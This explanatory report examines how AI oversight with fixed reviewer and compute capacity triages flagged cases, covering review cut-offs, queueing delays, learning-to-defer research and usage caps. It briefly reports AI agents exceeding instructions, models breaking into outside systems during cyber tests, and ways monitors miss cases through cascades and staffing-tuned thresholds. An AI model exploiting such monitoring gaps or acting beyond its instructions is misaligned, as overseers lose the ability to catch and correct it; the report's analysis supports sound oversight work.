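# Triage and refusal of cases when AI oversight has fixed resources

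## What is being rationed when AI oversight runs short?

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems and their users do, such as whether someone is planning an attack with a chatbot's help, whether a user has written about suicide, or whether an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) has gone beyond its instructions. Companies that run large AI services leave most of this checking to software because there is too much activity for people to read. The software usually flags far more for closer review than the staff can look at. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal AI activity a week, and people read about 50.

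The scarce resource is capacity, which is the number of cases, or minutes of review, that the available computing power or staff can handle in a given time. A case is one item that may need a decision, such as a conversation, an account, an agent's action, a claim or an appeal. When capacity does not cover all the cases, somebody has to rank them by priority, which is called triage. The lowest-ranked cases still have to be handled somehow, and turning users away without hearing them is one of the options that use less capacity.

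### The path of a case

A case usually starts with a detector. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's main detectors as classifiers that run during the conversation. Each is a Claude model prompted or specially trained to recognise one kind of violation. Other software compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, and users can send in reports. A detector or a report produces a flag, which marks a case that may need attention before anyone has established whether there was a violation.

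Flagged cases wait in a queue, and those still waiting make up the backlog. A reviewer opens a case, reads the surrounding conversation and decides. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company's reviewers can dismiss a case, find a violation or send the case up for closer investigation, which the company reserves for a "limited subset of cases". Escalation means passing a case from software to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior or specialised one. If the company bans the user, the user can appeal, which creates a new case that someone has to read. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company will answer appeals "as soon as we can".

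### Three caps

Computing power is the earliest constraint because it limits how much traffic gets a careful automated check before anything is flagged. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan picked out. This arrangement is called a cascade: a check that uses little computing power runs on everything, and one that uses more runs only on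 what the first passes on. A cascade makes huge volumes manageable, but anything the first check misses never reaches the second.

Review minutes bind in the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Reviewers can keep up only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time one item takes at the proper depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V grows and C does not, the easiest way to restore the inequality is to reduce L, and nothing visibly breaks when a company does so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to research on patent offices, where examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less, granted more, and granted patents that were on average less valid. Patent examination differs from reading chatbot logs, but the pressure on the reader is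 much the same. The paper advises setting a maximum load per reviewer and, once the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers, all of which leave L unchanged.

Escalation staff, who are the investigators, clinicians and senior decision-makers handling cases that ordinary reviewers cannot settle, are the last resource to run short. A company cannot hire many of them in a week. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model such a team as a queue with a fixed service rate. In their model, escalating a case delays every case behind it, and the harm from that delay can far exceed the expert's fee. They also derive a load above which no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely.

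Raising one limit tends to shift the shortage to a later stage. More computing power for detectors produces more flags for reviewers, and more reviewers produce more escalations and bans, which lead to more appeals.

### Ten million conversations a day

An imaginary chatbot service, with figures invented for illustration, gives a sense of the scale. Its users hold 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 deserve a person's attention. A detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). The service's 20 reviewers each read for six hours a day and spend ten minutes on each case.

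| Quantity, per day | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 100 × 90% | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999,900 × 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| All flags | 90 + 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Cases that the reviewers can read | 20 × 36 | 720, about 7% of flags |
| Real cases among 720 drawn at random | 720 × 90 / 10,090 | about 6 |
| Reviewers needed to read every flag | 10,090 / 36 | about 280 |

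Fewer than one flag in a hundred is real, although the detector sounds excellent, because real cases are so rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) divides the share of real cases that a tool flags by the share of harmless ones that it flags, which here gives 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. If π is the proportion of real cases in the traffic, flags are right half the time only when this ratio reaches (1 − π)/π. That means a ratio of 99 if one case in a hundred is real, but about 100,000 if one in 100,000 is, as at the imaginary service. A table in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same effect at less extreme rates. When attacks fall from 1% of interactions to 0.1%, the share of an unchanged defence's interventions that hit a real attack drops from 47.6% to 8.3%.

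The service could try to read everything with the staff it has. That would leave 43 seconds per case.

The service could also make its detector more selective. Monitoring tests often take this approach, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that in practice review capacity sets the tolerable false-positive rate, not a target for the share of flags that are correct. To get down to 720 flags and still catch its 90 real cases, the service would need a false-positive rate of about 0.006%, a sixteenth of the present one. Raising the detector's threshold that far would probably miss some real cases. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the same detection pipeline caught 26% of bad cases with a review budget of 1%, 44% with a budget of 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%. There may also be no suitable threshold, because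 detector scores come in steps. If more than 0.006% of harmless conversations share the highest score, every threshold that flags anything flags too many conversations.

The remaining hope is to choose better from the queue, and some formulas for choosing the 720 do much better than a lottery. Anthropic's figures show how much can depend on that choice. Its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, close to the rate invented for the imaginary service, but people read about one flag in 2,000, compared with one in 14 at that service. Software filters and summarises the flags before a person sees any. How well it does this is hard to know because Anthropic, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

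### Five fates of a flagged case

A flagged case can end in one of five ways.

- Reviewed in time: a person reads it while a decision can still make a difference. In one incident at OpenAI, which Pistillo and colleagues recount, the monitor flagged a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes and a person was looking three minutes later. Stopping the agent's run took two and a half hours even so.
- Reviewed late: a person reads it after the harm, or after the user has given up. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. At 50 readings a week, the last of them would wait nearly two years, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency.
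- Auto-cleared: software closes it as harmless and no person has read it.
- Blocked by default: the system refuses the request or suspends the account, and nobody looks further. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that on detecting a problem the company will typically warn the user or block the reply.
- Dropped: nobody decides anything, and the case lapses.

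Dropped cases are the hardest to document because they leave so little record. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT output and got one response, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone at OpenAI may have read the other 19 without replying. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it aims to review user reports "as quickly as possible", but it sets no deadline and does not promise that a person will read each one.

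When nobody reviews a case, the company applies a default action, either allowing it, blocking it or leaving it waiting. In the example, 9,370 flags a day go unread, so the default action applies to about thirteen times as many cases as the reviewers handle. If the company leaves them all waiting, the backlog after five days is nearly 47,000 flags, which would take the whole team 65 days to review.

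### Two senses of "legitimate case"

People who complain that legitimate cases get no hearing can mean two different things. One is under-review, in which a real danger that deserves review, such as a user who is in fact planning an attack or close to suicide, gets human attention too late, gets too little of it, or gets none. The other is wrongful refusal, in which the company turns away an innocent person who deserves access, such as a novelist whose murder scene trips a classifier, and never corrects the error.

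The default action for unread flags seems to trade missed dangers against lost access for innocent users. Of the 9,370 unread flags, about 84 are real and about 9,290 are harmless. Allowing them all would let about 84 dangerous conversations continue, while blocking them all would cut off about 9,290 innocent users a day.

Yet blocking can fail on both counts. If one in ten of the innocent users appeals, and an appeal takes as long to read as a flag, a team that can read 720 cases a day will receive about 930 appeals. Appeals will pile up even if the reviewers stop reading flags, and if they do stop, nobody will learn which of the blocked users were dangerous. A refusal may send a would-be attacker to another service, and it does little for a person in crisis. Blocking also has no effect on the ten real cases that the detector missed.

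Appeal volumes are large enough to make this a practical concern. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The overturn rate, the share of appeals in which the original decision was reversed, was therefore about 11%. The error rate for all bans could be different, because the great majority of banned users never appealed and those who did were not a random sample.

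### Capacity, threshold or detector

Suppose a user plans violence in a chatbot conversation and carries it out, and the company does nothing. One possible cause is a shortage of reviewers. In that case, the detector flagged the conversation, but the case sat in the queue or software closed it, and a reviewer would have acted on it if one had been free.

Alternatively, a reviewer may have read the case and judged that it fell short of the company's standard for acting. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A reviewer can find a conversation disturbing, apply that standard correctly and decide not to notify the police. The standard may be wrong, but adding reviewers to apply it would not change the decision.

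Some cases never reach reviewers because nothing flags them. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot named Ash, sampled 20,000 real sessions and used a language model to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model picked out 800 sessions. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of these; clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 as real. Extra staff behind the classifier would not have found those 80, because nothing had put them in a queue. Most did not end badly, as the study counted three failures of the whole system, chatbot included, among the 800. A detector's output can also fail to reach reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both the blocking and the logging of contractors' chats, so none of that traffic reached review, however many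 reviewers were on duty.

A company should be able to tell these causes apart in a given case from its own records, which show whether a flag existed, when somebody opened it, and what that person decided. Outsiders seldom see these records.

Even the records can mislead, though, because a staff shortage changes the other two settings. In Wang and Rachev's model, the best policy raises the threshold for sending a case to a person as the backlog grows, so a case that would have reached an expert on a quiet day stays with the software on a busy one. A company that tunes its detector to the size of its team shifts the detector's threshold in the same way. If the imaginary service sets its detector to produce just 720 flags a day, some real cases will fall below the new threshold. The log for each of them will show no flag, which looks like a failure of detection, even though the service chose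 that threshold to suit its 20 reviewers.

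## How does a fixed capacity decide which cases people see?

The imaginary service's reviewers can read only 720 of its 10,090 flags a day, so the service has to choose which ones they see. Reading a case is useful only if it might change what happens to the case. Sorting the flags by risk, meaning the estimated chance that each one is harmful, and reading from the top wastes much of the reviewers' time, because the software has already blocked many of the riskiest cases.

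### The review cut-off

The value of reviewing a case is the expected loss if nobody reads it minus the expected loss after somebody does. The loss without review depends on the default action. Suppose that a case is harmful with probability p, that letting a harmful case continue causes a loss of H, and that blocking an innocent user causes a loss of W. The expected loss from leaving the case unread is p × H if the service allows unread cases and (1 − p) × W if it blocks them. These expressions also give the value of review by a perfect reviewer, who always reaches the right answer in time and so reduces the loss after review to zero.

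Now let case i have value vᵢ and take tᵢ minutes to read, and let C be the minutes available. The service wants to

maximise Σ xᵢvᵢ subject to Σ xᵢtᵢ ≤ C,

where xᵢ is 1 if somebody reads the case and 0 if nobody does. One way to solve this is to put a price λ on each minute. Reading case i then brings a net gain of vᵢ − λtᵢ, which is positive when

vᵢ / tᵢ > λ.

If the required value per minute is too low, too many cases pass this test and the minutes run out. The service raises it until the cases that pass just fill the time available. This value is the review cut-off, and nobody reads cases that fall below it. No other selection does better with the same minutes, because it would have to drop cases above the cut-off to make room for cases below it.

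The cut-off is also the value of one more minute of review, which economists call a shadow price. If the cut-off is 0.1, a reviewer who adds six hours of review a day prevents losses of roughly 36 a day, which the company can compare with a day's wages.

A cut-off depends on the day's capacity and the day's other cases, so falling below it says nothing about whether a case is harmless.

### Ranking by value and ranking by risk

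Three invented cases show how far the two orders can differ. The reviewer is perfect, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

| Case | Chance of harm | Default action | Loss if the default is wrong | Minutes to read | Value of review | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Blocked | 1 | 10 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.005 |
| B | 30% | Allowed | 10 | 10 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 40% | Allowed | 10 | 40 | 0.40 × 10 = 4 | 0.1 |

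The order is A, C, B by risk and B, C, A by value per minute. In 50 minutes, a team following the risk order reads A and C and prevents an expected loss of 4.05, while a team following the value order reads B and C and prevents an expected loss of 7. The first team spends ten minutes on A, which the service has already blocked, and the block turns out to be right 19 times out of 20.

The rule can go slightly wrong when cases are large compared with the time available. With 40 minutes, a team following the value order reads B, has too little time left for C, and reads A instead, for a total of 3.05. Reading C alone would have prevented 4. The shortfall is never more than the value of the first case that does not fit, so it hardly matters to a team that reads hundreds of ten-minute cases, but it could matter to three investigators whose cases take a week each.

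The default actions in the table may be poor ones. If a wrongful block costs 1 in cases B and C as well, the service should block both by default. Blocking B without reading it would cost 0.7 on average instead of 3, and blocking C would cost 0.6 instead of 4. The value of a review then falls to 0.07 a minute for B and 0.015 for C, although the order stays the same. With these costs, blocking is the better default whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A review is worth most at that probability and less on either side of it, which is the argument for sending borderline cases to people. Blocking by default saves reviewers' time, but in cases like B, seven in ten of the blocked users are innocent.

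Real reviewers make mistakes, which can make a review do more harm than good. Suppose a reviewer misjudges one in ten harmful cases and one in ten harmless ones, and unblocking a harmful case counts as a loss of 10. Leaving A alone gives an expected loss of 0.05, while reading it gives 0.955, nearly all from harmful cases that the reviewer lets through. Reading B still prevents an expected loss of 2.63. The example slightly understates reviewers' accuracy, because they can see the detector's score and would hesitate to unblock a case marked 95%. The error rate may also change over a shift, which is why *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) trains a system to track whether its reviewer has recently been right.

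### How long a case waits

The calculation so far assumes all the cases are present at the start. In practice they arrive through the day, and a correct decision is worth little if it comes after the harm.

The simplest model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that follow an exponential distribution. Most reviews are therefore short and a few are long, and knowing how long a review has already taken doesn't help predict how much time remains. The load, r, is the average number of cases that arrive in the time an average review takes. At a load of 0.9, new cases bring enough work to keep the reviewer busy 90% of the time.

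The average wait follows in two steps, with time measured in average review times. If a new case finds L others ahead of it on average, counting the one on the reviewer's desk, it waits W = L. A general result known as Little's law says that the average number of cases present equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. That time is the wait plus the review, so L = r(W + 1). Putting the two together gives W = r(W + 1), or

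W = r / (1 − r).

| Load | Average wait, in review times | With ten-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | just over 3 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 16.5 hours |

Raising a reviewer's load from 90% to 99% gets a tenth more work done but makes the average case wait eleven times as long. A company that keeps its reviewers busy every minute therefore causes long delays. Waits are shorter in larger teams, but they still rise sharply near full load. When twenty reviewers share one queue, the average case waits about 0.3 review times at 90% load and just under 5 at 99%.

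Priority classes protect the urgent cases. Suppose high-priority cases make up a load of 0.30 and low-priority cases a load of 0.65, with the same average review time, and the reviewer always finishes a case before starting another. An arriving high-priority case waits for any review in progress, which takes 0.95 review times on average because the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. It also waits for the high-priority cases that came before it. If r₁ is the high-priority load and r the total load, then W₁ = r + r₁W₁, which gives

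W₁ = r / (1 − r₁) = 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4.

A low-priority case waits for everything already ahead of it, and also for every high-priority case that arrives while it is waiting. Counting those in gives

W₂ = W₁ / (1 − r) = 1.36 / 0.05 ≈ 27.

Without priorities, everyone would wait 19 review times. With them, each high-priority case waits about 18 fewer and each low-priority case about 8 more. There are more than twice as many low-priority cases, so the average wait is still 19. Priority adds no capacity, but it is worth having if a minute's delay does more harm in the cases it moves forward than in those it moves back.

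### Starvation

At a load of 100% or more the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a steady state. Suppose the low-priority load rises from 0.65 to 0.75, which takes the total to 1.05. The wait for high-priority cases rises only from 1.36 to 1.43 review times, so someone who watches only that queue will see little sign of a problem. But the low-priority backlog keeps growing by one case every 20 review times. If reviews average ten minutes and reviewers work six hours a day, that is nearly two cases a day for each reviewer.

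Which low-priority cases get seen depends on the order in which the reviewer takes them. If she takes the oldest first, she reaches each one eventually, but the wait keeps lengthening. If she takes the most valuable first, she never reaches those at the bottom because better ones keep arriving, a problem called starvation. If high-priority work fills all of her time, the whole low-priority class starves. Reserving some time for neglected cases, or raising a case's priority as it ages, would prevent starvation but leave less time for more valuable cases.

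The imaginary service is far past the point where backlogs begin. It receives about 14 times as many flags as its reviewers can read, so the order of review can change which flags go unread but not the share that do, which is 93%. If the service marks more than about 7% of its flags as high priority, those alone will exceed the reviewers' capacity, and the rest will go unread. A company can reach this point without receiving more flags, just by adding categories to its urgent list one at a time.

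When cases arrive faster than the service can review them, the queue keeps growing unless the service turns some away on arrival and lets the default action stand. The service therefore has to choose which cases to admit.

### Deferral with a fixed budget

Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related problem called learning to defer, in which they train a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Early versions handed over the cases where the system had low confidence. Later ones also estimate how likely the person is to be right, since handing over a case helps little if the person will find it just as hard.

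The idea of rationing human effort in this way goes back to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019). In the paper, a planner has a set of cases and a budget B of human effort, which might be counted in doctors' opinions or minutes. The planner gives some cases to the algorithm alone and divides the budget among the rest to minimize total error. In the simplest version, every case that goes to people gets the same effort. The planner then ranks cases by a triage score, the expected human error minus the expected algorithmic error, and automates those with the highest scores. If all errors are equally bad, the triage score is the value of a review with its sign reversed.

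Raghu and colleagues tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for diabetic eye disease. They trained one neural network to make the diagnosis and two more to predict where it and the doctors would go wrong. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone and about 4% for the diagnostic network alone. Dividing the photographs between them lowered it to about 3.5%. Doctors were more likely than the network to be right on about 5% of the photographs. Automating the easy photographs also freed doctors' time, so several could look at a hard one.

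The algorithm also made no errors at all on some large groups of images. Ranking images by the algorithm's own uncertainty identified an error-free group containing 35% of them, and ranking by the predicted errors of both the algorithm and the humans raised this to 44%. Clearing such images automatically would be safe as long as future cases resemble those in the test. But the algorithm may start to make errors on such images, particularly if users are trying to find cases it gets wrong.

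The triage score depends heavily on the error predictions. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the true difference in error, which nobody would know in practice, the results improved much further. They suggest that better triage might bring larger gains than a better diagnostic algorithm. The assumption of a fixed batch would fail at a company's review desk. In the study, all the photographs were there at the beginning and none became more urgent while it waited.

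A single budget also doesn't account for differences between reviewers. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, a rule that assigns each case separately will send them all to her. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by capping the number of cases each reviewer gets per batch. A batch might be a day's work, since a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a given day. The paper's system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case. A solver then searches for the assignment of the whole batch that minimises the expected cost of errors within everyone's limit. Only this last step uses the limits, so the company can change them when somebody is ill without retraining the system.

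DeCCaF was tested on synthetic applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model raised alerts, which DeCCaF divided among a classifier and nine analysts. In the main setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. At the lower of two alert rates, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was as follows.

| Way of handling the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts |
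|---|---|
| Reject every application | 4.79 |
| Classifier decides alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment within the limits | 4.0 |
| Earlier deferral method, adapted to the limits | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

So about half of the improvement over the classifier came from using the analysts at all, even when the system assigned their cases at random. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% across six scenarios. DeCCaF beat the earlier deferral method in five of them. The comparison was inconclusive in the sixth, where a wrongful rejection had a very low cost, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment there either. Its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance in that scenario.

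The analysts were also synthetic. Alves and colleagues generated the analysts' decisions with a formula that flipped the correct answer more often for some kinds of application than for others. Each analyst's simulated track record came from about 2,900 randomly assigned alerts. Real reviewers' errors may not follow such a simple formula. And once a company starts choosing which reviewer gets each case instead of assigning cases at random, its new records no longer give a fair comparison between reviewers.

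(A budget can mean something else in this literature. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, limit how often the system consults experts during training, and cut those consultations to below 40% of the usual number. This makes a deferral system cheaper to build, but it puts no limit on the cases that reviewers receive once the system is running.)

### Deferral to a queue

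*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) also accounts for the time that posts on a social platform wait for human review. It cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. For each new post, the software decides whether to leave it up and whether to add it to the review queue. When a reviewer becomes free, the software also picks the next post for them to review.

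The software can identify a post's type but not how harmful that particular post is. A harmful post does damage in every period it stays up, and removing a harmless one also causes a loss in every period. By default, the software leaves the post up or removes it, whichever has the smaller expected loss. The value of reviewing the post is that loss multiplied by the number of periods for which people will look at it.

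Lykouris and Weng use this definition to criticise platforms' common practice of sending people the posts whose average harm score is closest to the borderline. An invented example with two types of post shows the problem. Posts of the first type are all mildly good or mildly bad, at −0.1 or +0.1 with equal chances. Their average is zero, exactly on the borderline, but a wrong decision about one matters little, and a review reduces the expected loss by only 0.05 per period. In the second type, nine in ten posts are harmless at −1 and one in ten is very harmful at +5. Their average is −0.4, so the software leaves them up, and a review reduces the expected loss by 0.5, ten times as much as for the first type, even though they are further from the borderline.

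Their policy, BACID, admits a post to the queue if

β × (loss per period) × (periods of life) ≥ posts of the same type already waiting,

where β sets how much weight errors get against delay. With an invented β of 0.1, a post that would lose 0.5 an hour for 48 hours scores 2.4, so the software admits it only if at most two of its kind are waiting. The number of posts in the queue serves as a changing cut-off. When a reviewer is free, the software picks the type with the most posts waiting, after allowing for how quickly people can review that type.

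Their main result concerns regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised benchmark that has limited reviewers but reviews every admitted post immediately. If the software decides everything, or people must decide everything, regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. Under BACID it grows only with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts stay visible 100 times as long, the bound rises tenfold. They also prove that no deterministic policy can improve on this square-root growth. The guarantee weakens as the number of types increases, so a further version groups types that take similar time to review.

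A queue like this also determines what the software can learn, because only reviewed posts get a correct label. If the software wrongly classifies a type of post as safe, it will stop sending that type to reviewers and will get no labels to correct the mistake. Lykouris and Weng therefore let the software put a post into a separate priority line when the right default for its type is uncertain. That line holds at most one post at a time, so these posts cannot take up all the reviewers' time.

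The model's least plausible assumption is that a reviewer sees the true harm of whatever she reads. The model also assumes that harm is spread evenly over a post's life. This suits a rumour that people keep reading, but it suits a user planning an attack much less well, because a review may prevent all of the harm if it happens before the attack but none of it afterwards.

In Wang and Rachev's model, the bar for escalation rises with the backlog, but it also depends on how reliable the software is. The software's error rate changes as the world changes, which they call reliability drift, so the same risk score can mean more danger this week than last. Wang and Rachev compare the expected cost of letting the software decide with the expert's fee plus the cost of lengthening the queue. They prove that the bar should fall when the software becomes less reliable, with the extra cases held in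 the queue for a while.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the expected loss from automating a case is 10 times its risk score on a normal day and 20 times during drift. The expert's fee is 1, and adding a case to a short queue causes a further loss of 1. The system should then escalate cases with scores above 0.2 on a normal day and above 0.1 during drift. The lower threshold sends more cases to the experts, and the queue fills. If adding a case to the longer queue causes a loss of 3, the threshold rises back to 0.2. A case then needs the same score to reach an expert as on a normal day, even though the expected loss from automating it has doubled.

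Wang and Rachev's theorems show which way the bar should move, but how far it should move depends on each company's costs. The policy also depends on whether drift has begun, which the controller in the model can observe directly. A company would more likely have to infer this from reviewed cases, whose results arrive late when the queue is long.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, leave out the waiting and generalise the cut-off. Each agent, human or machine, must handle a fixed share of the cases over the long run, such as 90% for a model and 10% for an expert. They prove that the best policy gives each agent a for some constant λₐ and assigns every case to whoever has the highest

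(chance of being right on this case) − λₐ.

The constant is the agent's own shadow price, which is higher for agents in greater demand. With only two agents, the rule becomes a single threshold on the difference in how well they would handle a case. If the expert is better at everything, she should get the cases where her advantage is largest. These may not be the hardest cases, since the expert and the model could both be guessing on those.

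An agent that is worse overall can still be the better choice for some cases. Wu and colleagues compare two language models on multiple-choice questions. One answers 47% correctly and the other 32%, but the weaker model does better on college chemistry.

In practice, nobody knows in advance how much to subtract from each agent's score. Wu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running count for each agent, which goes up when the agent receives more than its share and down otherwise, and subtracts a multiple η of that count from the agent's score. A small η loses little accuracy in the long run but lets an agent run further over its share for a time. They prove that the lost accuracy is at most proportional to η, apart from the loss due to learning, and that the overrun is at most proportional to 1/η. They report consistent gains over random assignment for human annotators, ordinary classifiers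 and language models.

Fixed shares suit an oversight team poorly because its capacity doesn't grow with the number of flags. A reviewer who can read 36 cases a day can cover 9% of 400 flags but only 0.9% of 4,000. The main setting also assumes that the correct answer becomes known right after each decision, including decisions the machine made alone.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where feedback is more limited and more realistic. A language model answers a stream of questions and gives each answer a confidence level. The system either sends the answer out or passes the question to a queue of experts. Nobody learns whether an answer that was sent out was right, and the verdict on a deferred question comes only when an expert reaches it.

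If the accuracy at each confidence level were known, the best policy would be to defer a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for adding one more question to the queue. Saketos and colleagues give a formula for clearing a queue when no more questions arrive, which shows how quickly the penalty for adding a question can rise. Suppose each waiting question adds a penalty of 0.01 per round and the experts finish one question every two rounds on average. Adding a question then increases the total penalty by 0.02 if the queue is empty and by 1 if 49 questions are already waiting. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 and the expert's fee is negligible, the system should defer once the chance of error exceeds 0.2% with an empty queue, or 10% with 49 questions waiting.

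The accuracies are not known, so the system can make the same mistake as a content moderator. After a few lucky answers at one confidence level, it may treat that level as safe and stop sending those cases to experts, whose verdicts would have revealed the error. KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it defers more at the beginning and less as verdicts come in. Unlike Lykouris and Weng's software, it needs no separate queue for learning.

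Regret here is the total extra loss compared with a policy that knew the accuracies from the start. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the average extra loss per question shrinks over time. If every confidence level is clearly on one side of the deferral threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

Saketos and colleagues also gave a small Qwen model 50,000 medical exam questions and compared KL-PBD with a method that ignored the queue. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when the experts could clear every deferred question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping regret low when they were slower. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer and has to use the model's answer, however doubtful it is.

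In this model, the experts are always right, which is a reasonable simplification for exam questions with an answer key. But a reviewer deciding whether a murder scene belongs to a novel or a real plan has no answer key, and the system may learn her mistakes.

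## How is limited computing power shared between users and safety checks?

The language models that check conversations need the same kind of hardware as the models that answer users, so a company with a fixed amount of hardware has to divide it between the two. Users quickly notice a cut to their share because they hit a limit or get a worse answer, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice a cut to the checks.

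### Rationing service to users

Providers usually share computing power among users by capping usage. Anthropic gives subscribers one allowance that resets five hours after their first message and another that resets every week. Long conversations and higher effort settings use up more of the allowance, so the cap tracks computing power more closely than the number of messages. Subscribers who run out can wait, move to a more expensive plan or pay for extra usage, and verified accounts on the Ultra plan have no five-hour limit. On the free plan, the number of messages allowed also varied with demand, according to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*.

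OpenAI used to cap free users' text chats in ChatGPT as well, with a limit that could vary with "system conditions". In August 2026 it removed the cap and moved free users to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Luna is the cheapest model in its family. Free users and Go subscribers cannot choose the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, even for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI therefore now rations ordinary text chats by model quality instead of by number of messages. Image generation, voice, file uploads and data analysis still have their own limits, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

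Paying users also get smaller models once they use up an allowance. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for those who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Currently, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who reach the weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro get GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting.

Demand varies over the day, and computing capacity left unused at night cannot be saved for the morning. In March 2026 Anthropic made the five-hour allowance run down faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time for free, Pro and Max users. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Pro subscribers were the most affected, while only about 2% of those on Max 20x, a higher tier, would see a real difference. In May the company gained more computing power and dropped the peak-hour reduction on its coding tool, Claude Code, for Pro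 and Max accounts, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Developers who send requests through software rather than a chat window can choose how much priority their requests get. OpenAI sells a discounted service called Flex processing for work that can wait. When capacity is short, a Flex request may fail with a "Resource Unavailable" error, and the developer isn't charged for it. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Fast mode*, developers can pay twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol to get replies up to 2.5 times as fast. If a customer's fast traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may handle some of it at the standard speed and price.

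So developers who choose the discount know they will lose service first. Priority also depends on price among people who use the chatbots directly. Anthropic promises Pro subscribers "priority access" in busy periods, though it does not guarantee them uninterrupted service. A free user can therefore wait behind a subscriber whose question is less urgent.

Providers differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI tells developers in each response which speed they got, and ChatGPT notifies users when they reach a limit. Anthropic warns on its help pages that limits may change "to manage capacity", but users have to find out for themselves when and by how much. PiunikaWeb reported that an Anthropic staff member explained the peak-hour change in a thread on X after days of complaints. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* reproduces his message, dated 26 March. Anthropic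 had announced the reward for avoiding those hours more formally earlier that month, in *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, which gave exact dates and times for doubled off-peak allowances.

### What a cascade costs

A strong check on every conversation would take a lot of hardware away from these users. A cascade avoids most of that expense. Suppose the cheap check costs c₁ per conversation, the dear check costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share q of the traffic. The average cost per conversation is

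c₁ + q × c₂.

Running a first check on every case and passing a fraction q of them to a second, more intensive check uses c₁ + qc₂ compute per case on average, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute each check uses per case. This is less than running the second check on every case whenever c₁/c₂ < 1 − q. For example, a first check that passes on half the cases saves compute only if it uses less than half as much per case as the second.

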